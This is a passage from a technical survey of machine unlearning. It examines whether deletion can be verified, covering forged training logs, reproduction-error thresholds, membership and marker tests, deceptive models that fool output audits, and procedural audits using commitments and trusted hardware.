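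Doing nothing about the deleted 2 gives nearly the same distribution of outcomes as retraining without it, because two other 2s remain in the data and the deleted one made little difference. After one step, no outcome is more than 1.2 times as likely under one procedure as under the other, which corresponds to a certificate with ε = 0.18 and δ = 0. A differentially private model also meets the definition unchanged. These cases don't discredit the definition, because the comparison of distributions prevents an owner from satisfying it by doing nothing when the record clearly changed the model.

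The premise that the same weights are reachable with and without the record holds if the forged log has zero error, because the log then describes a training run that could have happened. If the verifier tolerates any error, the premise may fail, because the errors can all point in the same direction and add up. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 records, every minibatch contains all of them, and one weight responds only to record 7, which pulls it from 0 toward 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step moves that weight by at most 0.00001. After 300,000 steps it has reached 0.95, so the model has almost completely learned the record. A forged log that replaces record 7 at every step has an error of at most 0.00001 per step, so a verifier with that tolerance would accept it. But the final weights cannot be reached without record 7, because training without it would leave that one weight at 0.

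### The reply about resampling

Thudi and colleagues anticipate the objection about distributions. They reply that if a forging map exists, the company can also change how it draws minibatches from the retain set so that the distributions match. It assigns each substitute minibatch the combined probability of all the original minibatches it replaces.

After deleting one of the 2s, for example, the company could announce that it trains on 1, 2, 2 and 3, but draws minibatches with an average of 2 in 40% of steps and the other two kinds in 30% each. Retraining by this rule has exactly the same distribution as the original training on all five numbers. If unlearning only requires the distributions to match, the company doesn't need to change the model.

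This reply works against a definition that requires only that some way of training on the retain set would give the same distribution. The definitions of Bourtoule and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues are stricter, because they fix the training algorithm in advance and require the same algorithm to be used on the retain set. If that algorithm draws every pair of records with equal probability, the probability of each average is compared with 33.3%, and a company can't switch to 40% to suit the result.

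The 40% is also a problem because the company can get that figure only by counting pairs in a dataset that still includes the deleted 2. The record is no longer on the list of training data, but it still determines how often the other records appear. Copying a sampling rule from the old dataset therefore also fails to meet the looser definition of Koloskova and colleagues, whose reference procedure must never use the forget set.

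For the deleted 3, the reply works only if the verifier tolerates errors of 0.25. No draw from 1, 2, 2 and 2 averages 2.5, so resampling cannot otherwise match the original distribution.

The reply does matter for auditing, though. An auditor who receives a single log can't tell whether the company drew its minibatches evenly or by a special rule, since both could have produced the same list. A company could claim one sampling rule and use another. The auditor therefore can't use the log to check whether the company met the definition, although this objection doesn't refute the definition itself.

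### Ill-defined or merely unverifiable

Thudi and colleagues tend to conflate these two things. They write that a forgeable model is both unlearned and not unlearned. That follows only if being unlearned is a property of the weights rather than of how the company produced them. Either the company used the 3 in the first training step or it didn't, even if two 2s would have had the same effect. Forging shows that it may be impossible to tell from the weights and the log whether it did.

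*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* defines an unlearning algorithm as two separate parts, a mechanism that updates the model and a certificate that the mechanism does what it should. It cites the 2021 critique as a reason to develop certificates as rigorous as proof of learning.

The distinction also matters for a broader claim in the published version of the critique. Thudi and colleagues argue that, because different minibatches can produce the same training steps, nobody can attribute a model's unfairness to particular data without further restrictions on how the model was trained. A single log can't settle whether particular data made a model unfair, but a company could train many models with the suspect records and many without them, then compare how often the models in each group are unfair. This comparison would be meaningful even if a model in one group happened to have the same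 weights as a model in the other.

The critics and the people they criticize are closer on the practical conclusion than the abstract suggests. Thudi and colleagues say that unlearning requires both a procedure with the right properties and evidence, which outsiders can examine, that the company carried it out correctly. Bourtoule and colleagues had already named a correctly implemented algorithm as the provider's evidence, but they assumed that the provider was honest. Dropping that assumption is the critique's most valuable contribution.

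Forging also weakens certified unlearning less than the statement that it "invalidates all existing approximate approaches" suggests. In the same sentence, Thudi and colleagues allow that approximate methods can justify unlearning by the process they carry out, though not by its outcome. They compare their position to differential privacy, which also provides guarantees about algorithms rather than individual outputs. The certificate of Guo and colleagues is this kind of guarantee, a proof about what a removal procedure does to every dataset. It meets the requirement that the procedure have the right properties, but neither it nor a proof that SISA is exact shows that the company ran the procedure.

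*Forget Unlearning* gives a separate reason to examine the procedure. Some methods speed up later deletions by storing partial results, which may still contain traces of deleted records. *Forget Unlearning* shows that such a method can satisfy the usual guarantee for each model it releases and still reveal a deleted record over a series of releases. The paper therefore requires that a company keep no hidden data that deleted records could have influenced. An auditor can't check that by examining one released model.

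Thudi and colleagues suggest checking the procedure with verifiable computation, which uses cryptography to prove what a computer did with which data. They concede that this wouldn't be enough by itself, because a company could secretly find substitute minibatches and then run a verifiable computation on them. Some further rule would have to limit where training data may come from. They can't say what rule, because their theorem proves that forgeries exist without showing what they look like.

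A forgery can exist without being easy to find, which limits what the critique implies about real companies. A single forgery is enough to refute a definition, but to deceive an auditor, a company has to find one for its own data, at its own minibatch size, with an error small enough to pass as ordinary rounding. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that for several kinds of model, the data points that could replace a given record make up a vanishingly small share of all possible data, so a company is unlikely to find one by chance.

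## Whether a forged training log would be caught

An auditor who recomputes a forged training log will usually find small errors. Recomputing an honest log also produces errors, so the auditor has to tell the two kinds apart. Researchers disagree about how hard that is.

### Denying that a record was used

In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) show that forging can also be used to dispute a claim that a model was trained on particular data. Suppose a photographer runs a membership inference test and accuses a company of training on her picture. The company replaces every minibatch in its training log that contained the picture, then gives the court the forged log. Kong and colleagues call this log a "proof of repudiation". It shows only that the company could have obtained nearly the same model without the picture, which they argue is enough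 to raise reasonable doubt.

To forge a separate log for every one of 50,000 records, with 200 candidate minibatches for each, a company would have to compute 10 million minibatch gradients per training step. Kong and colleagues reduce this to about 6,000 by reusing substitute minibatches and logs. At each step they split the data into five parts and, for each part, find one good minibatch that contains none of its records. They can use that minibatch as the substitute for any record in the part. They also use each forged log for ten records.

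They tested the method on LeNet5, the small digit classifier that Thudi and colleagues had used, and on two larger networks trained on CIFAR-10. After replaying the training on the substitute minibatches, they ran standard membership tests on the original and replayed models. The results matched for at least 98.8% of the MNIST images and 87.8% of the CIFAR-10 images. Images also appeared in the forged logs about as evenly as they do in ordinary training, so an auditor who only counted appearances would not detect the forgery.

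Two models can get the same results on membership tests even if their weights differ measurably, so agreement on those tests is a lenient standard. An auditor who recomputes a training log compares the weights. Kong and colleagues write that the auditor can set the tolerance to allow for different hardware, but they don't work out how large it should be. They also assume that the accuser doesn't know the exact size of the training set, because the forged log has to leave out at least one record.

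The method fails for unusual records. In logistic regression, each record's gradient is a multiple of the record itself. If only one patient in a dataset has a certain rare disease, no other record can change the weight for that disease, so the company has nothing to substitute for that patient's record. Kong and colleagues prove a result of this kind and expect outliers to cause the same problem in other models. People with unusual data are especially exposed to membership inference, but a company would also find it hardest to deny having used their data.

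Criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt. In civil suits over privacy or copyright, courts in the United States and many other countries decide which account is more likely, so showing that another history was possible helps less. A forged log helps a company even less when the company has the burden of proving that it deleted a record.

### The case for accepting no error

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, see no reason for an auditor to allow any tolerance. If the auditor uses the same random seeds, software and hardware as the company, repeating an honest step gives exactly the same weights.

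They then ask whether a forger could reach zero error by using other records from the same dataset. Swapping one minibatch for another leaves the update unchanged only if the gradients removed and the gradients added have exactly the same total for every weight. There are far too many combinations to try, so they use a shortcut based on odd and even numbers.

Baluta's doctoral thesis, *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), illustrates it with three records and three weights. The computer stores each gradient as a whole number of quarters:

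| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record A | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Record B | −8 | 5 | 8 |
| Record C | 1 | 8 | 4 |

Adding and subtracting whole numbers can give zero, which is even, only if an even number of them are odd. Here each row and each column contains exactly one odd number, so any selection of records gives an odd, and therefore nonzero, result for at least one weight. This means no minibatch made from these records can exactly replace another. For larger tables, a standard method for solving linear equations can be used to check whether any selection gives even results in every column. If none does, exact forging with those records is impossible at that step; otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

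Baluta and colleagues applied the test to 55 checkpoints from the kinds of network used in the forging papers, with 25,600 candidate images for each checkpoint. It ruled out exact forging every time. The test took about 23 seconds per checkpoint for LeNet5 and 2.7 hours for the largest network, which has 5.7 million weights. The result depended on numerical precision. On five LeNet5 checkpoints, the test never ruled out forging when numbers were kept to 13 binary digits after the point, but always did with 21.

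The proof has several limits. An exact copy of the deleted record has the same gradient, so a forger can swap it in with no error. The test also can't succeed if there are more records than weights. Baluta gives the example of a language model with about 220 million weights and a training collection of about 365 million web documents. The proof covers one step at a time, with substitutes from a fixed dataset, so it doesn't rule out a completely different series of checkpoints that ends at the same weights.

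The proof also assumes that the order of additions doesn't matter. But it does in floating-point arithmetic, which most training uses, because the computer rounds after each addition. When Baluta and colleagues added up the gradients of one minibatch in 1,000 random orders, they got 1,000 different totals.

Later training makes such differences much larger. In one test, two copies of a model differed by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ because of the order of addition. After one more epoch, the largest difference in any weight was 0.0003, and after five it was 0.003. Baluta and colleagues take this as a reason to reject even tiny forging errors. An auditor who repeats the whole run from the start would see forging errors grow, but an honest run on another machine would drift in the same way. If the auditor reloads each logged checkpoint before recomputing the next step, neither kind of error builds up. The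 choice of tolerance then depends on the size of single-step errors.

### How large the errors are

Suliman and colleagues measured both kinds of error in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. They consider zero tolerance unrealistic when the auditor doesn't have the original hardware and software. Even on the same machine, auto-tuning usually causes errors. The software times several routines for the same calculation and picks the fastest, but the choice can vary from run to run, and different routines may add numbers in different orders.

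They trained four models and saved a full log for each. They reloaded every checkpoint, recomputed the next step, and repeated this ten times, recording the largest distance between the recomputed and logged weights. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the largest error for any model was about 10⁻⁶. Changing the minibatch size from 50 to 2,000 changed the errors by at most a factor of ten, and larger models did not have larger errors.

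Developers often save time by doing part of the training with 16-bit numbers, whose lower precision can make the reproduction error up to 1,000 times larger. The two common formats are float16 and bfloat16, and bfloat16 keeps fewer digits.

| Model and data | Weights | Largest error, float16 | Largest error, bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, census records | 1,601 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
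| LeNet, MNIST digits | 61,706 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Transformer, film reviews | 657,758 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | not given |
| VGG-mini, CIFAR-10 images | 5,742,986 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |

Suliman and colleagues then ran the existing forging attacks on these logs. When they replaced every example in a minibatch, the forging error was at least 10,000 times the largest reproduction error in 32-bit and float16 training, and about 100 times in bfloat16. An auditor who knew the normal reproduction error would easily catch these forgeries.

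A company that wants to hide one record has an easier task, because it can replace a single example and keep the rest of the minibatch. In these tests, the forging error was sometimes close to the reproduction error and sometimes almost 100,000 times larger. In bfloat16 with minibatches of 100, it was at most about ten times larger, which leaves the auditor little margin for telling a forged log from an honest one.

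The range is wide because the difficulty of forging a step depends on how well the model already predicts the example. If the example's loss is low, its gradient is tiny, and the forger can substitute another example with a tiny gradient. Early in training the gradient is often large, and good substitutes are hard to find. The forger has to replace the example in every epoch, not just at the easy steps, so an auditor with limited time should check plenty of early steps.

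By this measure, the forging error of about 10⁻⁶ that Thudi and colleagues reported for LeNet5 is large. It is about 100 times the reproduction error for LeNet in 32-bit training on a single type of GPU, which was about 10⁻⁸. But the evidence against forging comes from fairly simple attacks, which either search random minibatches or swap in the most similar example of the same class, and a better attack might leave smaller errors.

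### Why a fair threshold is hard to set

To test the effect of hardware, Suliman and colleagues recomputed LeNet's training steps on two types of GPU, an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100. They did this with auto-tuning on and in a deterministic mode, which fixes the order of the calculations on a given type of GPU. With minibatches of 100, the largest errors were roughly:

| | Same type of GPU | Other type of GPU |
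|---|---|---|
| Auto-tuning on | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Deterministic mode | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

Deterministic mode gives the zero error that Baluta and colleagues want, but only if the auditor uses the same type of GPU. When the GPU types differed, it gave larger errors than auto-tuning did.

Suppose an auditor tests an RTX 4090, sees errors of up to 10⁻⁸, and sets the threshold there. An honest company submits a log from a V100 run in deterministic mode. When the auditor recomputes the steps, the errors reach 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the threshold, so the auditor rejects the log. Raising the threshold to 10⁻⁶ would let this log pass, but it would also let through every forged step with an error between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. Some of the single-example forgeries had errors only about ten times the ordinary reproduction error, so they could fall in that range.

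The auditor can avoid the problem by renting the same type of GPU and installing the same software, if the company recorded both. Suliman and colleagues accept that high-stakes uses such as medical models may justify zero tolerance. But the original hardware may no longer be available, and a run spread over many processors is much harder to repeat exactly than one on a single GPU.

A forger who knows the threshold in advance can also exploit it by filling a log with invented checkpoints very close together, as Suliman and colleagues describe in their attacks on proof of learning. In one version, the learning rate is so small that every step passes the check, whatever data the log lists. An auditor might well find such a small learning rate suspicious, and keeping the threshold secret would make the attack harder.

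### Inventing data that match a gradient

The forger could also invent records instead of choosing them from the existing dataset. If an invented minibatch produced exactly the right gradient, the auditor would see only the ordinary reproduction error.

When each minibatch contains one example, two different examples can't produce the same gradient in the fully connected classifiers that Suliman and colleagues analyse. The gradient for the first layer's biases (constants added to each neuron's input) gives an error signal, and the gradient for that layer's weights is the same signal multiplied by the example. Together, these two gradients determine the example.

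Larger minibatches give the forger more freedom, because only the average has to match. Suliman and colleagues prove that infinitely many altered minibatches have the same gradient if

d × b > h × (d + b)

where d is the number of values in each example, b is the number of examples and h is the number of neurons in the first hidden layer. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. For a network with 100 neurons in that layer, any minibatch of at least 115 images meets the condition.

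Most of these solutions aren't valid images, though. A stored pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255, but a solution may contain fractions or negative numbers, which an auditor can reject. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find a solution made up of valid images. They conjecture that finding one is computationally infeasible but have not proved it.

Dixit and colleagues approach the question by measuring how much of the space of possible data would serve a forger. Their "forging set" contains every data point whose gradient is within a tolerance ε of the gradient of the record to be replaced. For linear regression and one-layer neural networks, the volume of this set shrinks at least in proportion to ε. For a broader class of models, they prove a bound that shrinks in proportion to

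ε^((d − r)/2)

Here d is again the number of values in a record, and r is roughly the number of independent ways to change the record that barely affect its gradient. If d is 10 and r is 2, the exponent is 4, so making the tolerance ten times stricter makes the bound 10,000 times smaller. If r is 8, the exponent is 1, and the same change makes the bound only ten times smaller. The result is therefore weak for a model that ignores most details of its input.

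The bound requires the loss to be smooth almost everywhere and the gradients to vary regularly enough with the data. Dixit and colleagues also assume that the data are not concentrated in a few places, so that a region with a small volume also has a small probability. A dataset with many duplicates fits that assumption poorly. Text also fits the theory poorly because it consists of separate words rather than points in a continuous space.

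A small forging set doesn't stop a company from calculating a substitute. The substitute need not resemble the original, since two very different records can have almost the same gradient. Dixit and colleagues expect engineered records to look unusual, so an auditor could detect them by comparing the logged minibatches with ordinary data. A forger could use real records to make the log look normal, but these usually leave a measurable error.

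### What the auditor needs to see

All these checks require the log. An auditor who has only the final weights cannot recompute training steps or examine minibatches, so Thudi and colleagues' objection to judging unlearning by weights alone still holds. Their objection to logs is weaker because it depends on the auditor's threshold and hardware and on how much of the log the auditor can check.

An auditor who checks only part of a log can easily miss a forgery. In the SISA example, the deleted record appeared in 10 of the 1,875 steps used to train model 7. If the company forged those 10 steps, an auditor who recomputed 100 steps at random would have a 42% chance of including at least one of them. To raise the chance to 95%, the auditor would have to recompute about a quarter of the log. Recomputing all of it takes about as much work as training the model again, which Suliman and colleagues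 note may be impossible for large transformers trained on web-scale data.

Whether a forgery would be caught also depends on what the company made public before the dispute. If it released only the final weights, Baluta points out, it can later invent a dataset and a series of checkpoints to fit them. If it had already released the checkpoints and named the dataset, it can forge a log only by rearranging the records in that dataset, and the odd-and-even test can show that this is impossible. Cryptography may also help, and *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against both the random-search and similar-example attacks.

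## What tests on the finished model can show

Someone without a training log can still test the finished model by asking it for a deleted text, measuring its confidence about a deleted photograph, or comparing it with an earlier version. Such tests can give strong evidence that a company did not unlearn the data, but much weaker evidence that it did.

Suppose a test flags 1% of models retrained without the data and 20% of models that still contain traces of the data. If an auditor initially considers both kinds of model equally likely, they should be about 95% sure that a flagged model contains traces. If the test doesn't flag the model, the probability of traces only falls from 50% to about 45%. A more sensitive test would make this second result more informative, but auditors rarely know how sensitive a test is to traces that nobody has thought of.

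A pass also covers only what the test measured. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026), researchers planted a secret text in a language model's training data so that a particular prompt would bring it out. They then ran a standard unlearning method until the model passed a check for verbatim recall, but the prompt still produced the text every time. The retain set contained the documents that linked the prompt to the secret, so training on that set helped preserve the link.

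### Membership tests

After unlearning, a membership test has to distinguish a model that was trained on a record and then unlearned it from a model that was never trained on it. If the unlearning is exact, no test can do better than guessing.

Early evaluations mostly applied one rule to every record, such as treating any example the model was very confident about as part of the training data. This made weak unlearning methods look good, because some records are much easier than others. Suppose a model retrained without two photographs assigns the right answer a probability of 95% for the easy photograph and 55% for the hard one. An unlearning method that leaves both at 75% matches the average, and 75% is an ordinary value for a photograph. A tester who knows the normal value for each photograph would notice that both are wrong.

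In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and made each one unlearn 40 sets of 200 images from one class. For every image in the class, they recorded the confidence of 128 models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never seen it. They fitted a bell curve to each group's confidence scores, then checked which curve better fit a new model's confidence to judge whether that model had unlearned the image or never seen it.

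Before any unlearning, the one-rule test and the per-image test were both right more than 78% of the time. For the two best unlearning methods, the one-rule test's accuracy fell below 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The per-image test beat guessing by two to three times as much. Both tests ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so the one-rule test, which takes less computation, was still useful for comparing them.

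Hayes and colleagues also fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 planted ones, then tried to remove some of the planted ones. The per-example test stayed at least 80% accurate for invented private facts and false answers. For random strings, one method worked best after two epochs of unlearning. With more unlearning, the test became more accurate again, because the model then assigned the strings a much lower probability than a model that had never seen them would.

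To run the per-example test, an auditor needs the training and unlearning procedures, similar data, and enough computing power to train many models for comparison. The person who asked for deletion usually has none of these. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) that data owners don't even have one retrained model to compare with.

Deleting one person's record can also invalidate a reassuring test result for someone else's. Two of the unlearning methods that Hayes and colleagues tested made more than half of the remaining images easier to identify as training data. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes a similar effect after full retraining. When researchers removed the most exposed tenth of the records and retrained the model, other records became more exposed, perhaps because they were now the most unusual.

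Even an auditor who has a retrained model for comparison may reject a model that was correctly unlearned. Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, notes that two models retrained on the same data with different minibatch sizes can produce outputs different enough to fail a standard statistical test, although neither was trained on the forget set. The test proposed in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) checks whether the unlearned model is closer to a retrained model or to the original. It correctly passed the retrained models. Of the approximate methods, only training on random labels passed, while fine-tuning, pruning and a method that dampens selected weights failed. Ribero cautions that these were simplified versions of the methods.

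Requiring only that the edited model be closer to the retrained model than the original was is a lenient standard. If a model has a single weight, which is 3 in the original and 2 after retraining, an edited weight of 2.4 meets the standard even though 40% of the difference remains.

### From correct guesses to a bound on ε

In certified unlearning, a number called ε limits how much the unlearned and retrained models can differ. Sarmasarkar and colleagues use membership guesses to calculate a lower bound on ε. If a company claims that ε is 1 and the audit finds that it must be at least 5, the claim is false.

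Suppose the auditor sets aside six batches of training data. The audit then goes as follows:

1. A program picks three of the six batches at random and trains a model on them together with the retain set.
2. It applies the unlearning method to those three batches. The model should now contain no sign of which three it trained on.
3. The auditor examines the unlearned model's outputs and guesses the three batches. To prepare, the auditor has already done many practice runs with known choices and recorded how confident the resulting models were about each example.
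4. The program repeats the process with new random choices, and the auditor counts the correct guesses.

There are 20 ways to choose three batches from six, so a blind guess is right 5% of the time. If the method is certified with δ = 0, each choice leads to a distribution of models within ε of the same reference distribution. Any two choices are then within 2ε of each other, and the auditor can name the right three batches with a probability of at most

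e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 19)

If the auditor is right half the time, e^(2ε) must be at least 19, so ε is at least 1.47. In practice, the auditor counts the batches guessed correctly and lowers the bound on ε to allow for luck, so the bound is too high in at most 5% of audits.

For methods without a valid certificate, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used many more, smaller batches. On CIFAR-100, they set aside 4,500 single images and trained each model on a random half of them. The auditor guessed only the 3,000 images it was most sure about, after 50 practice runs. The lower bounds from ten test runs were often above 50 or 60 on images, but much lower on text from Shakespeare's plays:

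| Unlearning method | CIFAR-100, images set aside at random | CIFAR-100, images set aside mostly from separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton-type step | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Ascent on the forget set, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.2 |

The bounds for two methods with valid certificates, *Rewind-to-Delete* and the noisy fine-tuning of Koloskova and colleagues, were very low. Sarmasarkar and colleagues describe this as a sharp separation, but the numbers are not directly comparable. For noisy fine-tuning, they used six batches of 750 images and 100 test runs, so even a perfect score would have given a bound of only about 3.2 by their formula. They chose large batches because the auditor can't beat chance on small ones when the method is certified.

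The results for noisy fine-tuning also show that a low bound proves little. The audit found a bound of about zero even when the certificate allowed an ε of 100,000, which is no protection. The method may leak far less than its certificate allows, or the audit may be missing most of the leakage. Sarmasarkar and colleagues therefore tried a simple convex problem, where they expected the audit to be more precise. Their best bound there was 2.5, for a certified ε of 10.

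A high bound refutes a strong guarantee for the whole forget set but doesn't show that any particular image is badly exposed. Each forget set in the CIFAR-100 test contained 2,250 images, and their small individual effects add up, so a bound of 142.5 is consistent with an average ε of only 0.063 per image. The conversion also assumes δ = 0. Most certificates allow a small positive δ, so a high bound is evidence against them but doesn't strictly disprove them.

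The auditor has to rerun training and unlearning dozens of times, knowing the starting weights and the order of the data. This tests an algorithm rather than a particular released model. A regulator who has only a finished language model can't run this test, and a company could submit a sound algorithm for audit without using it on the model it sells.

### Markers planted before training

People can make a later test much easier by marking their data before they hand it over. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposed such a system, called Athena. Each participating user chooses a secret pattern of pixels and a random label, adds the pattern to some of their images, and gives those images the chosen label. A model trained on them learns to give that label to any image with the pattern, but otherwise behaves normally. After asking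 for deletion, the user sends the model new images containing the pattern and checks whether it still gives the chosen label.

Suppose the marker produces the user's chosen label on 80% of images if the company kept the data and on 10% if it deleted them. In 30 queries, the user would expect to see that label about 24 times if the data were kept and 3 times if they were deleted. If the user accuses the company only when the label appears at least 13 times, and the queries are independent, the chance of a false accusation and the chance of missing undeleted data are each below 1 in 100,000. In experiments by Sommer and colleagues, 5% of users marked half of their data, and 30 queries brought both error rates below 1 in 1,000. A standard defence against hidden patterns weakened the markers, but users could still detect undeleted data with high confidence.

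The user only needs to query the model, and doesn't need a retrained one. The user can try out the pattern before submitting the data to see how often the chosen label appears by chance. But the user must control the data and labels before training, so the method can't help someone whose photographs a company copied from the web. The company must also be unable to tell who is sending the queries, or it could treat the tester differently.

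A model can lose the marker and still be influenced by the removed records. Zhang and colleagues consider a dishonest company that retrains, but on retained records chosen because their effect resembles that of the removed ones. On CIFAR-10, these models passed the marker test 99.7% of the time, compared with 99.8% for honestly retrained ones. They would also pass a zero-tolerance check of the training log, because every logged step happened. This isn't exact unlearning, since the removed records still influence which others the company uses.

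However, the company may gain little from this. Before deletion, the CIFAR-10 models scored 100 out of 100 on the images in question. They scored 83.6 after honest retraining and 83.8 at best after the dishonest version, so the dishonest version kept little that this score could detect. It also took at least as much computation as honest retraining.

Zhang and colleagues' other method, which needs less computation because it edits an existing log, kept the score at 100. This was the highest score of any fraud in these experiments, but the method was also the easiest to detect. The marker test detected it almost every time, and most of its errors in the log check were just under 10⁻³. That is about a thousand times the largest errors that Suliman and colleagues measured when they recomputed honest steps in 32-bit arithmetic.

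### Comparing the model before and after

A company that keeps the original model can measure what unlearning changed. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) does this for language models by giving each text a score. The score is the log-probability of each token under the original model minus its log-probability under the unlearned model, averaged over the text. If the forget set has clearly higher scores than the retain set, the company can show that the change was concentrated on the data it was asked to remove. The paper tests eleven unlearning methods, mainly on invented facts about fictitious authors. The scores separated the two sets well for most methods, but usually did not for three of them.

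The score shows that the model changed, but not that the data's influence has gone. When the signal is weak, Tiwary and colleagues train the model to produce a stronger one. They keep training until the average difference on the forget set reaches 6, which makes a typical token about 400 times less likely than before. A company can therefore manufacture the evidence by training the model to produce it.

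This extra training makes it easier for outsiders to recognize the forgotten data, so Tiwary and colleagues add a filter. The original model drafts each answer, and the system rejects drafts that the score links to the forget set. They report that the filter makes the forgotten data much harder to recognize. But the original weights still produce the answers, so the company couldn't truthfully claim that its weights were trained without the deleted data.

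Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, show that a company can cheat several kinds of output test. They built image classifiers that gave the answers a tester would expect after unlearning, but left the earlier stages of the network's computation unchanged. They tried an accuracy test, a membership test and a comparison of outputs before and after the supposed unlearning. On average, these tests accepted 97.0% of the deceptive models when the request covered a whole class, and 97.7% when it covered individual images. Better statistics alone can't solve this, because the auditor calculates them from outputs the company controls.

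Zhou and colleagues therefore examine internal representations, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer. Their auditor runs the original and unlearned models on the requested data and on comparable retained data, then checks four things:

- whether different units respond most strongly
- how far each example's representation has moved
- whether the example still has the same nearest neighbours
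- whether it still lies close to other examples of its class

At least two of these must have changed more for the requested data than for the retained data, by a margin that rarely appears when the examples are regrouped at random.

The test accepted 98.9% of genuine removals of classes and 94.9% of those of individual images. It rejected more than 99% of the deceptive models. However, the representations that the test examines were unaltered in those models, so this result is little evidence that the test would catch a company that designed a deception to pass it. Zhou and colleagues argue that such a deception would take far more resources. Incomplete unlearning is a more immediate problem. When they carried out only three quarters of a request, the test still accepted 84% of the results for classes and 65% for individual images.

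The auditor doesn't need the training log or direct access to the weights, but does need to run both models. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the software running them reports the internal representations honestly. If the company controls that software, it could fake the representations as well as the outputs. The auditor would also have to establish that the submitted model is the one customers use.

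### What an audit reveals about other people

An honest auditor may learn about people who never asked for deletion. *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) studies an auditor who can only query the model and a company that may carry out only part of the unlearning update. To catch the company, the auditor needs queries whose answers change noticeably when the forget set's influence is removed. If someone else's retained record affects the model in a similar way, the auditor can also tell from the same answers whether that record was in the training data.

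For convex models, Tang and colleagues prove a lower limit on this leakage. Leaving out terms that vanish for large datasets, it is

β ≥ min(κ, 1) × (1 − α − α′)

Here α is the chance that the audit accepts incomplete unlearning, and α′ is the chance that it rejects honest unlearning. β is the auditor's advantage over guessing whether a particular record is in the retain set, from 0 for none to 1 for certainty. κ depends largely on how closely that record's effect on the model resembles the forget set's. For the most exposed records, κ was at least 0.2 when the forget set was no more than a tenth of the data. In that case, if α and α′ add up to 0.1, β is at least 0.18, so an auditor who would be right half the time by guessing is right at least 59% of the time.

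Most people face a much smaller risk, because κ was close to zero for most retained records. κ also fell as the forget set grew, so an audit of one person's deletion can expose others more than an audit of a large batch can. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but Tang and colleagues saw the same general trade-off in networks trained on shopping records and on CIFAR-10. A company can protect the people in the retain set by adding noise to the model's answers or limiting the number of queries, but either measure also makes incomplete unlearning harder to detect.

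## Auditing the unlearning procedure

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for an honest service provider. To increase users' confidence, they suggest that the provider release its code and that the authorities responsible for the right to erasure inspect it. They consider this sufficient for SISA but concede that some providers can't be trusted. They leave open whether anyone could verify unlearning without trusting the provider.

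Thudi and colleagues dropped the assumption that the company is honest. They concluded that the only auditable claim a company can make about unlearning is that it used a particular algorithm designed to allow outside scrutiny.

Evidence for that claim can come from the company's own records, from trusted hardware or from cryptography:

| Kind of audit | What the company fixes in advance | What the auditor checks | What the auditor has to trust |
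|---|---|---|---|
| Code and records | Often nothing | Source code, shard lists, checkpoints, recomputed steps | That the company ran this code on these records |
| Trusted hardware | Fingerprints of the data, program and models | Signatures from the processor | The processor's maker, and a program without bugs |
| Cryptographic proof | Commitments to the data, program and models | The proof | Standard cryptographic assumptions, and a correctly written program |

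Zhou and colleagues object that auditing the procedure requires compatible algorithms, stored records or special infrastructure. A company that made no preparations before training may therefore have nothing to show an auditor.

### Code and records

Source code shows what a program would do, but not that the company ran that version or that it didn't also train another model elsewhere. The auditor therefore needs the list that assigns records to shards and slices, along with the checkpoints and training settings.

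SISA reduces the computation this kind of audit requires. In the example with 20 shards of five slices, deleting a record from slice 4 requires repeating 60% of one shard's training, so an auditor who recomputes all of it does 3% of the work of training the whole system. However, Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Proof of Unlearning* that the company would have to hand over models that it may regard as trade secrets. The auditor also has to tolerate some reproduction error, and a forgery could fall within that tolerance.

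A list of shard and slice assignments is weak evidence if the company writes it after the deletion request. If the record was really in shard 3, the company could list it in shard 7, retrain model 7 and leave model 3 unchanged. Or it could list the record in slice 5 instead of slice 1, and redo only a third of the shard's training instead of all of it.

The company can prevent such suspicions by publishing a hash of the list before training. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string, so if the company later changes an entry, the list's hash will no longer match the published one. Cryptographers call a published value that fixes hidden data a commitment.

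A commitment should also keep the data secret. A plain hash may not, because someone could find a person's salary by hashing every plausible salary and looking for a match. Adding a long random number to the data before hashing prevents this.

### Trusted hardware

Weng and colleagues built their audit system on Intel's SGX, a processor feature that runs a program in a protected area of memory called an enclave. The computer's owner shouldn't be able to alter what happens inside. The processor signs a statement about which program ran in the enclave and what it produced, and outsiders can verify the signature.

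Weng and colleagues want to prevent three kinds of fraud. A company could pretend to unlearn a record from a model that was never trained on it. It could run the unlearning procedure incorrectly, or it could retrain correctly but keep answering customers with the old model. To cover all three, the enclave signs the original training, the retraining and later predictions.

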